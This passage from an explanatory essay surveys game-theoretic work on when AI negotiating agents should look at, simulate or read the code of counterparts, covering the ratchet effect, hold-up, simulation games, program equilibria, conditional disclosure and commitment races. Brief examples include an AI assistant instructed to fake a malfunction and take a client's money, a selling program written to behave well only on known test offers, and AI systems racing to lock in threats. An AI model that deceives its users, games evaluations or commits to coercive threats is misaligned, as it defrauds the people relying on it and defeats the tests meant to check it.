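The supplier can therefore raise the share of costly requests from 20 percent to 37.5 percent before blind cooperation fails. Over that range, the average amount that the agent passes up in a round, compared with defecting, rises from 2.6 to 4. This gives a measure of how much exploitation a blind cooperator will rationally put up with. In general, the limit is

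h = (a/(1 − w) − cL)/(cH − cL).

The limit rises with the value of the relationship, so the partners an agent most wants to keep can exploit it the most. If w is 0.85 instead of 0.8, the supplier can make 58 percent of its requests costly, and if w is 0.9, it can make all of them costly.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) models a similar case, in which a proposer needs approval from an uninformed responder. The proposer's best commitment is to limit how often it proposes harmful policies, so that the responder keeps approving. If the responder would approve anyway, the proposer gains nothing from the commitment. A proposer that can't commit to a strategy may still benefit from committing to learn less.

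The limit of 0.375 protects only an agent that knows h. If the supplier quietly raises h to 0.5 and the agent still believes it is 0.2, the agent will keep granting requests it should refuse. The agent could audit old requests after answering them, which would reveal how often they were costly without revealing whether the current one is. This doesn't work when the hidden fact is the counterpart's lasting type, because last month's credit file would also reveal what the agent would find today.

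When suppliers' types are lasting, no single supplier controls the share of weak suppliers, but a buyer known for never checking types will tend to attract weak ones. Once more than 37.5 percent of its suppliers are weak, a buyer that doesn't check should defect against all its suppliers.

### Holding back to avoid harsher terms

When an agent can't find its counterpart's type in a file, it may have to infer the type from the counterpart's behavior, which the counterpart can change to hide it. Even a low production cost is a weakness in price negotiations, because a supplier that can make boxes cheaply can survive a lower price. Economists call it the *ratchet effect* when someone holds back because performing well today would bring more demanding terms tomorrow. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions garment workers at Levi's who hid inventory to avoid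 looking too productive.

Laffont and Tirole modelled a regulator that pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The firm knows how efficient it is, while the regulator sees only the final cost, which also depends on how hard the manager works. If the first-period cost reveals the firm's efficiency, the regulator will offer second-period terms that leave the firm no profit. When efficiency can take any value within a range, no first-period payment scheme gets every firm to reveal its efficiency.

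In the proof, a firm pretends to be slightly less efficient than it is. It loses very little in the first period, because a small departure from the best choice barely reduces its profit. Its gain in the second period is proportional to the size of the pretence. For example, if overstating its cost by x loses the firm x² now and gains it x later, then overstating by 0.1 loses 0.01 and gains 0.1.

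If the regulator can bind itself, its best policy is to offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. A regulator that visibly forgot everything between periods would also offer the same scheme twice, because it would face the same problem each time. A purchasing agent that deletes its order history each year might get more honest behaviour from its suppliers, if they believe it really does so.

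Patience on both sides doesn't solve the problem. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (2020) studies a principal who watches a partner's performance and can end the relationship. A bad type of partner can boost its performance to look good. As both sides become extremely patient, the bad type boosts its performance at almost full intensity, and the principal learns nothing useful. This again happens because the principal can't commit to not using future information.

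Dealing with many counterparts can help an agent commit to not exploiting what they reveal. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), in *Turning the Ratchet*, give the example of a retailer like Walmart, which buys from thousands of suppliers with private information about their costs. Suppose the retailer promises good terms to suppliers that reveal low costs, and everyone can see whether it keeps its promises. If it imposes worse terms on one supplier too soon, the others will stop revealing anything, so it may prefer to keep its promises.

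In the best arrangement for the retailer, low-cost suppliers reveal their type a few at a time. Each gets generous terms for a period, after which the retailer pays it only its cost. Suppliers reveal themselves gradually because the retailer has a reason to keep its promises only while it still has something to learn. With patient players, the scheme works if what the retailer stands to learn is worth more than the promised rewards and the inefficient output that comes with them. The scheme also gives suppliers a firmer reason to punish a broken promise than the strong suppliers had for punishing a look, because suppliers that have not yet revealed their type are protecting themselves.

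### Investments that the other side can capture

A counterpart can sometimes change its type, for example by investing in a lower production cost. The danger is *hold-up*, in which one party makes an investment suited to a particular partner, who then takes the proceeds. Suppose an order of boxes is worth 12 to the food company and costs the box maker 8 to produce. A special cutting machine costs 3 and would reduce the production cost to 2. After the box maker decides whether to buy the machine, the purchasing agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

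If the agent can see the production cost, it will offer 2 to a box maker that has the machine. The box maker would lose the 3 it spent on the machine, so it doesn't buy one. The agent then pays 8 and earns 4.

The agent can't encourage investment by not looking here. If the agent always offered 8, the box maker would always buy the machine, and the agent would then do better to offer 2. If the agent always offered 2, the box maker would never buy the machine and would reject the offer. In equilibrium, the box maker buys the machine 40 percent of the time and the agent offers 8 half the time. The agent still earns 4 on average, and the box maker still earns nothing. This example mirrors one in Krähmer's *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments* (2024), where the buyer invests and the seller sets the price.

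Gul (2001) proved the general result behind this example in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*. Gul also found that if the uninformed side can make repeated offers in quick succession, the investor invests efficiently, although the uninformed side still takes all the surplus. So one side's ignorance can increase the total gain.

Krähmer showed that the investor does gain when each additional improvement is harder to achieve than the last. Suppose the box maker chooses the probability f that research will reduce its cost to 2, and pays 3f + 3.75f² for the research. It will then choose f = 0.4 even if it expects an offer of 8. At that probability, the agent has no reason to offer less. The box maker earns 0.6 on average, the agent earns 4, and the investment is efficient. Raising f further would cost the box maker more than it would gain, so it doesn't invest enough to make a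 low offer worthwhile for the agent.

Being able to look can even harm the agent. Hermalin and Katz (2009), in *Information and the hold‐up problem*, established conditions under which being able to observe an investment hurts the observer, helps the investor and reduces total surplus. In the cutting-machine example, a contract works better than either looking or not looking. If the two sides agree on a binding price of 6 before the box maker buys the machine, the agent earns 6 and the box maker earns 1.

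### Not listening to excuses

In the envelope game, ignorance makes an agent's promise to cooperate believable, but it can also make a threat believable. Suppose a purchasing agent threatens to drop any supplier that delivers late, and a replacement would be worth 5 to it. Half of the suppliers that deliver late are reliable companies worth 8, and the other half are worth 0. If the agent doesn't investigate, keeping a late supplier is worth 4 on average, so it carries out the threat. If it investigates, it will keep the reliable ones. They can foresee this, so the threat gives them less reason to try to deliver on time.

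*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that easier access to information about performance can weaken incentives, because it makes threats harder to commit to. Suppose a purchasing agent can investigate every late delivery in seconds. To keep its threat to drop late suppliers credible, it would have to show suppliers that it won't investigate. It would also have to ignore unsupported excuses, or every late supplier would send one. As a result, it would sometimes drop a good supplier.

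*Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer, 2010) found that restricting information can also strengthen the incentive to reveal private information. This fits the ratchet effect, where people hide what they can do because they expect someone to use it against them.

### Who wants to stay unknown

A strong counterpart may want the agent to know its type. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, analysed one-off contracts in which one side is tempted to break its word and only that side knows how strongly. In one example, a borrower offers an interest rate, a lender decides how much to invest, and a court seizes the borrower's assets if the borrower defaults. A borrower with few assets has less to lose by defaulting, so it can't credibly promise a high rate. By Li's formulas, a borrower with assets of 0.75 would earn 0.25 if the lender knew about them, and one with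 assets of 0.24 would earn 0.16. If the lender knows only that both kinds of borrower exist, both earn 0.16.

The strong borrower therefore loses when the lender doesn't know its type, with no gain to the weak one. The result assumes that a lender who receives an unexpected offer considers only the borrowers that could gain by making it. Li also found that when each extra grade adds to the cost of a credit rating system, the best system sorts borrowers into ordered bands and gives each borrower the terms that suit the weakest one in its band. An agent that doesn't want to know a supplier's exact finances could ask only for the supplier's band.

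*Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) found nearly the reverse in a repeated setting. A patient seller meets a long series of buyers, each of whom decides whether to trust it. Once trusted, the seller earns 1 from low effort, or 1 minus its cost of effort from high effort. Suppose a buyer gains as much from high effort as it loses from low effort. A seller whose cost is known to be 0.8 can earn at most 0.2 per round. If buyers think its cost might be 0.2, the same seller can earn up to about 0.53. A seller whose cost is 0.2 can earn up to 0.8, whether or not buyers know its cost.

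The high-cost seller earns more because buyers think it might be a low-cost seller and keep trusting it, even though in the long run it betrays them at least half the time. Each betrayal makes buyers more suspicious, so the seller has to rebuild its reputation. These payoffs are the highest possible in equilibrium, and in some other equilibria buyers never trust the seller. A box maker that deals with a long series of buyers may therefore benefit from their ignorance for years, while one negotiating a single large contract may not benefit at all.

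### When silence identifies the weak

If strong suppliers benefit from proving their strength, an agent may learn every supplier's type without looking. Suppose four suppliers are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 to a buyer. The buyer pays each supplier what it expects that supplier to be worth. If none of them provides evidence, each gets the average, 7, so the suppliers worth 10 and 8 do better by proving their worth. The average of the other two is 5, so the supplier worth 6 does the same, and the buyer can conclude that the silent one is worth 4. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) credits this argument, known as *unravelling*, to the economists Grossman and Milgrom.

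Unravelling requires evidence that the weak can't fake. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) allows for evidence of this kind: an AI agent can conceal a capability that it has but can't counterfeit one that it lacks. The buyer must also know that suppliers have the evidence, and providing it must be cheap. (A supplier that can inspect the buyer's code might disclose only to buyers that won't misuse the information.)

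Strong suppliers also need a reason to prove their type. In the example with 20 percent weak suppliers, a strong supplier earns 5 from a blind cooperator whether or not it proves its type, so it may not do so. If 40 percent are weak, the average temptation is 5.2, and a blind agent would defect against everyone, so no supplier would deal with it. A strong supplier then has good reason to publish its credit file, because the agent will cooperate once it sees the file. The agent will know that the remaining suppliers are weak, even if it never opens their files.

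An AI adviser can cause the same problem for the party it is trying to help. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker that doesn't know which. The payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first.

| Defender's type | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
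| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without advice, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses a minor attack. The defender gets 2.

The next version of the game adds an AI that knows the defender's type, can prove it publicly and wants to help the defender. When the defender is strong, the AI will prove it, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker knows this, so if it hears nothing, it concludes that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, for an average of −3.5. The AI would prefer to stay silent whether the defender is strong or weak, but the attacker won't believe that it would stay silent about a strong defender.

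Private advice can also harm the player who receives it. In a second example by Mattsson and colleagues, a defender can guess which of two equally likely states is true, or decline to guess. It loses 10 if it guesses wrong. Without advice, it declines, the attacker responds with a move that suits both of them, and the defender gets 3. If an AI can privately tell the defender which state is true, the defender will guess correctly. The attacker expects this and switches to its other move, which leaves the defender with 2. If the attacker didn't know about the AI, it wouldn't switch, and the defender would get 4.

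In both examples, the AI could restore the original outcome by committing in advance to reveal nothing. With the payoffs in the table, this commitment would lower a strong defender's payoff by 1 and raise a weak defender's by 12. A box maker could try this by configuring its selling agent never to discuss the company's finances and proving to buyers that the rule applies in good months too. The rule has to be in place before the agent sees the accounts, because if the agent adopts it afterwards, buyers will suspect that it is hiding bad results.

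## Whether to simulate a counterpart or read its code

To prove that its selling agent never discusses the company's finances, the box maker could let buyers read the agent's code. But a buyer with the code can also copy the agent, send the copy a series of low offers and see when it accepts. The copy gives the same answers as the original if it receives the same inputs, and the original never has to receive the test offers. A buyer can't rehearse like this with a human salesperson, who would notice and might behave differently next time.

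Running a copy of a counterpart to learn what it will do is called *simulation*. The box maker's cash position is the same whether or not buyers check its credit file, but it chooses its selling program and may choose a different one if it expects buyers to run copies.

### The simulation game

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, start with any game in which two players each choose from a finite list of actions. They then give the first player one more option, which is to pay a cost k, learn which action the second player will take, and make the best reply to it. If the second player's action is b, simulating earns the first player

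max over a of u(a, b) − k,

where a is the first player's action and u is its payoff. The simulation is always accurate, and it even predicts the outcome of any random choice the second player makes. The second player can't simulate in return, and either can't tell that it is in a simulation or can't react to the fact.

The value of information is what the first player would gain from a free simulation, given how likely the second player is to take each action:

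E[ max over a of u(a, b) ] − max over a of E[ u(a, b) ].

The value of information is the difference between the two sides of Blackwell's inequality, so it is never negative. In equilibrium, a player who simulates only some of the time must be indifferent between simulating and not simulating, so the value of information equals k.

### Simulation as a source of trust

In Kovařík and colleagues' main example, a client has $100,000 in savings, and a company offers an AI assistant to invest it. If the client hands over the money and the assistant cooperates, the client and the company split a $50,000 profit equally. But the company may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Without simulation, the client expects this and walks out.

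Now suppose the company shares enough of the code that the client can pay a programmer $7,000 to run a copy of the assistant in a sandbox. The client then trusts the assistant only if the copy cooperated. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with the client's first.

| Client's choice | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
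| Simulate | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If the client simulated every time, the company would always cooperate, and the client would be tempted to save the 7 by trusting blindly. But if the client always trusted blindly, the company would always defect. So each side has to be unpredictable.

Let x be the probability that the company defects. The client earns 25(1 − x) − 100x by trusting blindly and 25(1 − x) − 7 by simulating. These are equal when 100x = 7, so the company defects 7 percent of the time. The company earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not the client simulates. By defecting, it earns 150 if the client trusts blindly and nothing if the client simulates. These are equal when the client trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, and simulates with probability 5/6. On average, the client gains 16.25 and the company gains 25.

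The value of information is 100x, or 7, which is exactly what simulating costs, so the client makes no profit from any single simulation. It gains because the company expects it to simulate often. The old outcome also remains possible. If the client expects the company to defect at least 72 percent of the time, simulating isn't worth 7 and the client walks out, so the company has no reason to become more trustworthy.

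The client simulates five times out of six whether simulation costs 1, 7 or 14, because that proportion depends only on the company's payoffs of 25 and 150. The cost affects how often the company defects. If the cost falls from 7 to 1, the company defects only 1 percent of the time, and the client's average gain rises to 23.75. If the cost rises to 14, the company defects 14 percent of the time. Above 20, the client stops simulating and walks out. Kovařík and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. Between a finite number of threshold costs, the simulator's strategy can stay the same while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost.

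The client would do even better if it could commit to simulating the company slightly more than five times out of six. The company would then always cooperate, and the client would earn about 19.2. In the envelope game, the counterpart wants the agent not to look, but here the client is the one at risk and the company is happy to be simulated.

Kovařík and colleagues extended the result to every game in which both players would be better off if the simulated player could publicly commit to an action. As long as simulation is cheap enough, these games have an equilibrium with some simulation that both players prefer to any equilibrium without it. (The proof excludes some games in which the simulator has tied best replies.)

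### When the simulator loses

In other games, being able to simulate hurts the simulator. Kovařík and colleagues give an example that consists only of payoffs, which fit a negotiation over the price of boxes. Suppose the box maker can use one of two selling programs. The flexible program opens with a high price and lowers it if the buyer haggles. The fixed program quotes a moderate price and never changes it. The purchasing agent can accept the first price or haggle. Its payoff is listed first.

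| Purchasing agent's choice | Flexible program | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first price | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Haggle | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the agent can't simulate, the box maker does better with the flexible program whatever the agent does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0). The agent can work this out, so it haggles and gets 2.

If the agent can simulate for free, the box maker must consider how the agent will respond to each program. The agent will haggle with the flexible program, leaving the box maker with 1, but will accept the fixed program's price, giving the box maker 2. So the box maker uses the fixed program, and the agent gets 1. The box maker effectively moves first, like the leading firm in the duopoly, because the agent can predict what the box maker's program will do.

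The earlier equilibrium, in which the agent haggles blindly and gets 2, still exists when simulation is free, but it is fragile. If there is even a tiny chance that the box maker will use the fixed program by mistake, the agent does better by simulating than by haggling blindly. A box maker that expects the agent to simulate will then switch to the fixed program. If somebody paid the agent to simulate, the earlier equilibrium would disappear.

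A small charge for simulation doesn't protect the agent either. If simulating costs 0.2, in one equilibrium the agent simulates half the time and otherwise accepts the first price. The box maker uses the fixed program 90 percent of the time, and the agent earns 0.9.

The agent would therefore gain by getting rid of its simulator, as long as the box maker knew that it had. As in Chicken, the danger is that some sellers will use a fixed program regardless. If a fraction q of them do, an agent that always haggles blindly earns 2(1 − q) on average. Simulating would earn it 1, so haggling blindly is better only if q is below one half.

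### Where cooperation needs privacy

Sometimes both sides lose. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player invites another to start a business together. If the second player accepts, each stands to gain 100. The second player then puts the profit in an account protected by a four-letter password. The first player can leave the account alone or try to guess the password. A correct guess gives the first player 200 and the second −10, while a wrong guess puts the first player in jail, with a payoff of −999.

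There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation the first player doesn't guess and the business goes ahead. If simulation is cheap, the first player could run a copy of the second, see which password it chooses and steal the money. The second player expects this and turns down the invitation. Each loses the 100 it would have earned, and the first player would give up its simulator if it could prove that it had. A selling agent's reservation price, the lowest price it will accept, needs similar protection. A supplier may refuse to negotiate with a buyer that can find this price by repeatedly running a copy of the supplier's agent.

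No simple rule covers the effects of simulation. In a zero-sum game, it can only help the simulator and hurt the other player. In some games, both players do best when simulation takes some resources, but not a prohibitive amount, because the other player would exploit a simulator that never simulated, and a simulator that always did would exploit the other player. Determining whether simulation helps both players is computationally intractable in general. However, if simulation takes few resources and the payoffs contain no special coincidences such as ties, a computer can quickly find all the equilibria.

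### Programs that roll dice

A simulator that can predict random choices is unrealistic, because a program can draw random numbers from a source that its copy doesn't share. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) studied a simulator that shows only the probability of each action the other program might take. This limit removes the benefit of simulation in the simple trust game.

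In their version, if the client trusts the program and it cooperates, each side earns 20. If it defects, the client loses 100 and the owner gains 100. Simulating the program lowers the client's payoff by 2. Suppose the owner was planning to submit a program that always cooperates. It could instead submit one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, and a client that simulated it would still trust it. The owner can keep lowering the rate to 100/120, or about 83 percent, where the client expects to gain nothing by trusting. The client would then have been better off not simulating, because it lost 2 by doing so. Foreseeing this, it never simulates, and both sides again earn nothing.

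Kovařík and colleagues proved that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before choosing its own, this kind of simulation never creates an equilibrium that both players prefer. A supplier that asks for payment in advance is in this position, because it sees the money arrive before deciding whether to ship.

Simulation becomes useful again if the client can trust the program partially and the program can't detect how much it is trusted. Suppose partial trust earns each side 10 if the program cooperates. If the program defects, the client loses 25 and the owner gains 25. Once the program cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, a client that has simulated it will switch from full to partial trust, and the owner loses more from that switch than it gains from the extra defections. In equilibrium, the owner submits a program that cooperates about 88 percent of the time with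 probability 92 percent, and one that always defects with probability 8 percent. The client simulates about 31 percent of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without simulating. The client earns about 3.4 and the owner about 17.2. A purchasing agent could apply the same idea by dividing an order among several suppliers, provided that none of them could tell what share it had.

Random choices also solve the password problem. If the second player generates its password at random, a simulator learns only that every password is equally likely. The two can then do business and still use simulation for questions of trust. Kovařík and colleagues proved that in some games simulation benefits both sides only if it can't predict random choices. So a counterpart may be able to randomise what it needs to hide instead of asking the agent not to look.

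### When programs read each other

In the cases so far, only one party could inspect the other. In a *program game*, each party submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither party would gain by submitting a different one.

The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and a player who submits any other program instead faces defection and ends up worse off. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a general theorem by Moshe Tennenholtz,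 who introduced program equilibrium, that any payoffs the players' strategies can produce are possible in equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself against opponents trying to minimize its payoff.

The programs in that proof are brittle. If two companies write the same program with different spacing, the two versions will defect against each other. Oesterheld devised a more robust program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one cooperates without running a simulation and every program in the chain copies it. With ε = 0.05, this takes 19 nested simulations on average. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each program 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector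 5. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects would score 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, far less than the 3 it would score by cooperating.

Alternatively, each program can look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. This works in theory, but Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about a large neural network's output. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's code. Researchers have also begun testing language models in program games, for example in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

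An agent that refuses to read its counterpart's code gives up all of these equilibria, because the threat to defect depends on reading the code. Reading only part of it may not be enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that receive only partial information about each other. In the paper's terms, a player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. If both players can do this, the outcomes of the program game, leaving aside random choices of program, are exactly those of the ordinary game, so both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

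Suppose a purchasing agent tests a selling agent only on a fixed list of offers. The selling agent's developer can write a program that behaves well on those offers and badly on all others. The purchasing agent then learns nothing from the tests about what will happen in a real negotiation, unless the program can't distinguish the test offers from real ones. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other.

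### Revealing secrets only to a safe counterpart

An agent that declines to look also gives up harmless uses of the information. If a purchasing agent knew that the box maker was short of cash, it could offer to pay early, which might help the box maker a great deal at little cost to the buyer. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes programs that reveal such private information about their owners only if the other side's program has committed not to exploit it.

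Each program reads the other's code, then chooses whether to disclose its owner's type and what action to take. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, the parties have a plan for what each will do given everyone's types. If the other party has submitted the matching program, a program discloses its owner's type and follows the plan. Otherwise, it discloses nothing to that party and takes the action that holds the party to the lowest payoff.

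The model rests on strong assumptions. The programs must bind their owners, and each program must be able to respond to the others. Disclosure must be verifiable, so that a party can hide its type but can't fake one. The parties must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and share a random signal that they can use to coordinate.

Under these assumptions, the parties can achieve any feasible payoffs that give every type at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome, where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. When parties can only report their types, the outcome must also give them no reason to lie, which often rules out the efficient outcomes. That constraint doesn't apply here because nobody can lie about their type.

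DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the result with two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. The second country wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. The first country thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the second is strong, and makes an offer.

A strong country expects 0.6 from fighting and a weak one expects 0.2. If the first country offers 0.6, both types accept and it keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country accepts and a strong one fights, so the first country gets 0.8 or 0.2, for an average of 0.44. It therefore makes the low offer and sometimes ends up in a war that both sides would rather avoid.

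A strong country could prevent this by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first country could then attack. Proving its strength would get the strong country an offer of 0.6, which is no better than fighting, and it would also suffer the attack, so it keeps the inspectors out.

With conditional disclosure, the second country reveals everything, but only to a program committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a share equal to the second country's chance of winning. A strong second country then gets 0.7, a weak one gets 0.3, and the first country averages 0.46, all of which are better than before. The box maker would face a similar problem if its only way to prove that it had other buyers was to open an order book that also listed their names and prices.

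If the country could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, unravelling would make the conditions unnecessary. But *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the work, shows that conditions can still help when parties can disclose selectively. In its example, two firms bid for a prize, and both pay their bids whether they win or lose. Each knows only its own valuation s, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, neither reveals its valuation, and each earns s²/2 on average. If they revealed their valuations and let the firm with the higher one win with a tiny bid, each would earn almost s² on average, nearly twice as much. Conditional disclosure makes this possible because a firm that doesn't keep to the plan doesn't learn its rival's valuation.

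### Where conditional disclosure fails

DiGiovanni and Clifton also built a version out of programs that simulate each other, so the parties don't need identical code. Like Oesterheld's program, it sometimes cooperates unconditionally to avoid an endless loop, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. The most a party can gain by deviating is the highest payoff in the game multiplied by (1/(1 − ε)² − 1). That is about 2 percent of that payoff if ε is 0.01, and about 11 percent if ε is 0.05.

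There are bigger obstacles in practice. The purchasing agent has to prove that it will run the code it shares. The box maker's code may also contain its secrets, which the buyer would then learn by reading the code, before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, or letting copies of both agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that reports only the agreed results. That might be feasible for a conventional program that stores its reservation price in one file, but it is much harder for a neural network whose commitments are implicit in its parameters.

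The parties also have to agree on a plan, and there are many efficient plans that divide the gains differently. In the war example, the first country would prefer to offer 0.6 to a strong country and 0.2 to a weak one. This would also avoid war, but the first country would keep all the savings. If each side submits a program that accepts only that side's favourite plan, the programs may punish each other instead of cooperating. Programs from different developers may fail to recognise each other's commitments even when both implement the same plan. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that today's AI systems lack the necessary transparency and ability to commit, and present their result as an ideal to work towards.

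### What carries over to repeated dealings

These models describe single encounters, but parties that trade weekly have other ways to build trust. Suppose the client deals with the investment company repeatedly and leaves for good after a defection. The company earns 25 per round by cooperating or 150 once by defecting, so it will cooperate without any simulation if 25/(1 − w) is at least 150. This means w must be at least 5/6, the same as the probability of simulation in the one-off game. In a shorter relationship, the client can combine simulation with the threat of leaving. If w is one half, continued cooperation is worth 50 to the company, and the client needs to simulate only two thirds of the time to deter defection.

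This correspondence between simulation and repetition holds more widely. Cooper and colleagues showed that when programs simulate each other using a shared source of random numbers, their average payoffs match the per-round payoffs of a repeated game in which w is 1 − ε. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) found an exact equivalence to a repeated game when both players watch a simulation of their own encounter, in which the simulated players may be watching another simulation, and so on. Patient partners who deal repeatedly could therefore achieve most of the cooperation that programs can achieve in a single deal, so reading code is most valuable between strangers. Without shared random numbers, groups of three or more programs can't always achieve as much, because a program can defect at random without the others' simulations catching it.

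In repeated dealings, an agent can also have reason to stop checking to save money, not just to reassure its counterpart, since a partner with a good record needs less checking. In the simulated populations of *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025), strategies that stop checking a partner every round become more common and increase cooperation, most strongly when the temptation to defect is large. In an earlier model, *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020), such strategies do best in long relationships with moderate stakes. Language-model agents in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) also checked a partner much less after it had been reliable, but a single early failure largely prevented this reduction.

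Getting rid of a simulator protects a purchasing agent less in a weekly trade than in a single deal, because even an agent that can't run the selling program will notice after a few weeks that the price never moves. The box maker gets 0 instead of 1 each week that the agent haggles with a fixed program, but gets 2 every week once the agent gives in. With w at 0.98, as in a trade that both sides expect to last about a year, the box maker could hold out for 34 weeks and still come out ahead.

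Conditional disclosure has more to offer in a long relationship, but only if the commitment lasts as long as the information stays useful. If the purchasing agent's promise covered every later order, the ratchet effect would disappear. But companies often update their software. If the buyer can replace its program next Monday, a box maker that discloses its finances today is no better protected than if it had sent the buyer its credit file.

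## Committing before learning what others have committed to

Conditional disclosure needs lasting commitments, but an agent that can make them can also use them to press a demand. Suppose the purchasing agent locks itself into paying at most $1.00 a box. A selling agent that learns of this and takes the best deal still available will sell at $1.00. It would have done better to lock in a minimum of $1.20 before it learned anything. If both agents reason this way and lock in their prices at the same time, the box maker sells the food company no boxes.

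In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems could race to commit before learning what others have committed to, and so bind themselves too early.

### Why agents would commit too early

An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions, and not about how a situation arose, will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat if refusing would only make things worse. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does.

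"First" here refers to who adapted to whom, not to clock time. If a seller sets its price on Monday after predicting the buyer's limit, and the buyer sets that limit on Tuesday knowing nothing about the seller, the buyer has committed first, because only the seller adapted to the other.

An agent can lose its advantage just by thinking. If it works out what its counterpart will probably demand, it may then give in to that demand. Schelling's bargainer could avoid a threat by being away from the telephone, but this agent would have to avoid predicting the demand in its own reasoning. Agents would do better as a group if they thought longer before committing, but each one gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

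Even commitments meant as self-defence can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but define it by different standards of fairness. Suppose they have 12 to divide, one of them can use at most 6, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives 6 to each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have received, so the system that can use all 12 gets 8 and the other gets 4. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, one demands 8 and the other demands 6. Their claims exceed the 12 available, so both get nothing.

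Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing this outcome, but doesn't say it is the likely one. Human societies keep threats and damaging fights fairly rare, but software can adopt a drastic commitment by changing its code, and may be able to prove it has done so more easily than humans can. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that when agents can verify each other's decision procedures, aggressive commitments become more credible and so more attractive, although cooperative ones also become easier to verify.

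One objection is that an AI system rash enough to fall for this argument would fall for every other argument that it must act before it is too late, and would be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it. The objection also seems to underestimate the race to commit, because committing early can benefit an agent even when everybody understands the risk.

### A population of committers and waiters

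Kokotajlo's argument has no numbers, but we can do a simple calculation with the Chicken payoffs used earlier (2 each if both yield, 0 each if neither does, and if only one yields, 1 for that agent and 3 for the other). Suppose agents meet in random pairs. Some commit to holding course without knowing what their rival has done. The others wait, learn what their rival has done, and yield if it has committed. When two agents who wait meet each other, they settle on 2 each.

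Let r be the share of agents that wait. A committer gets 3 from each waiter and 0 from each fellow committer, so it averages 3r. A waiter gets 2 from each fellow waiter and 1 from each committer, so it averages 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. The two are equal when

3r = 1 + r, so r = 1/2.

Committing yields a higher payoff than waiting when more than half of the agents wait, and a lower one when fewer than half do. Since the more successful strategy spreads, the population settles at half committing and half waiting. A quarter of meetings then end in a collision, and agents average 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get if they all waited.

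Making collisions more destructive reduces the average damage they do, provided that agents know how many others will wait. If a collision gives each side −10 instead of 0, the population settles with 11 waiters for every committer. Fewer than 1 percent of meetings then end in a collision, and the average payoff rises to about 1.92.

An agent in a commitment race commits before it has learned much about the others, so it doesn't know how many of them will wait. Suppose all agents believe that 95 percent of the others will wait. Committing then has the higher expected payoff (2.35, against 1.95 for waiting), so they all commit and each gets −10.

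### What repetition and reputation change

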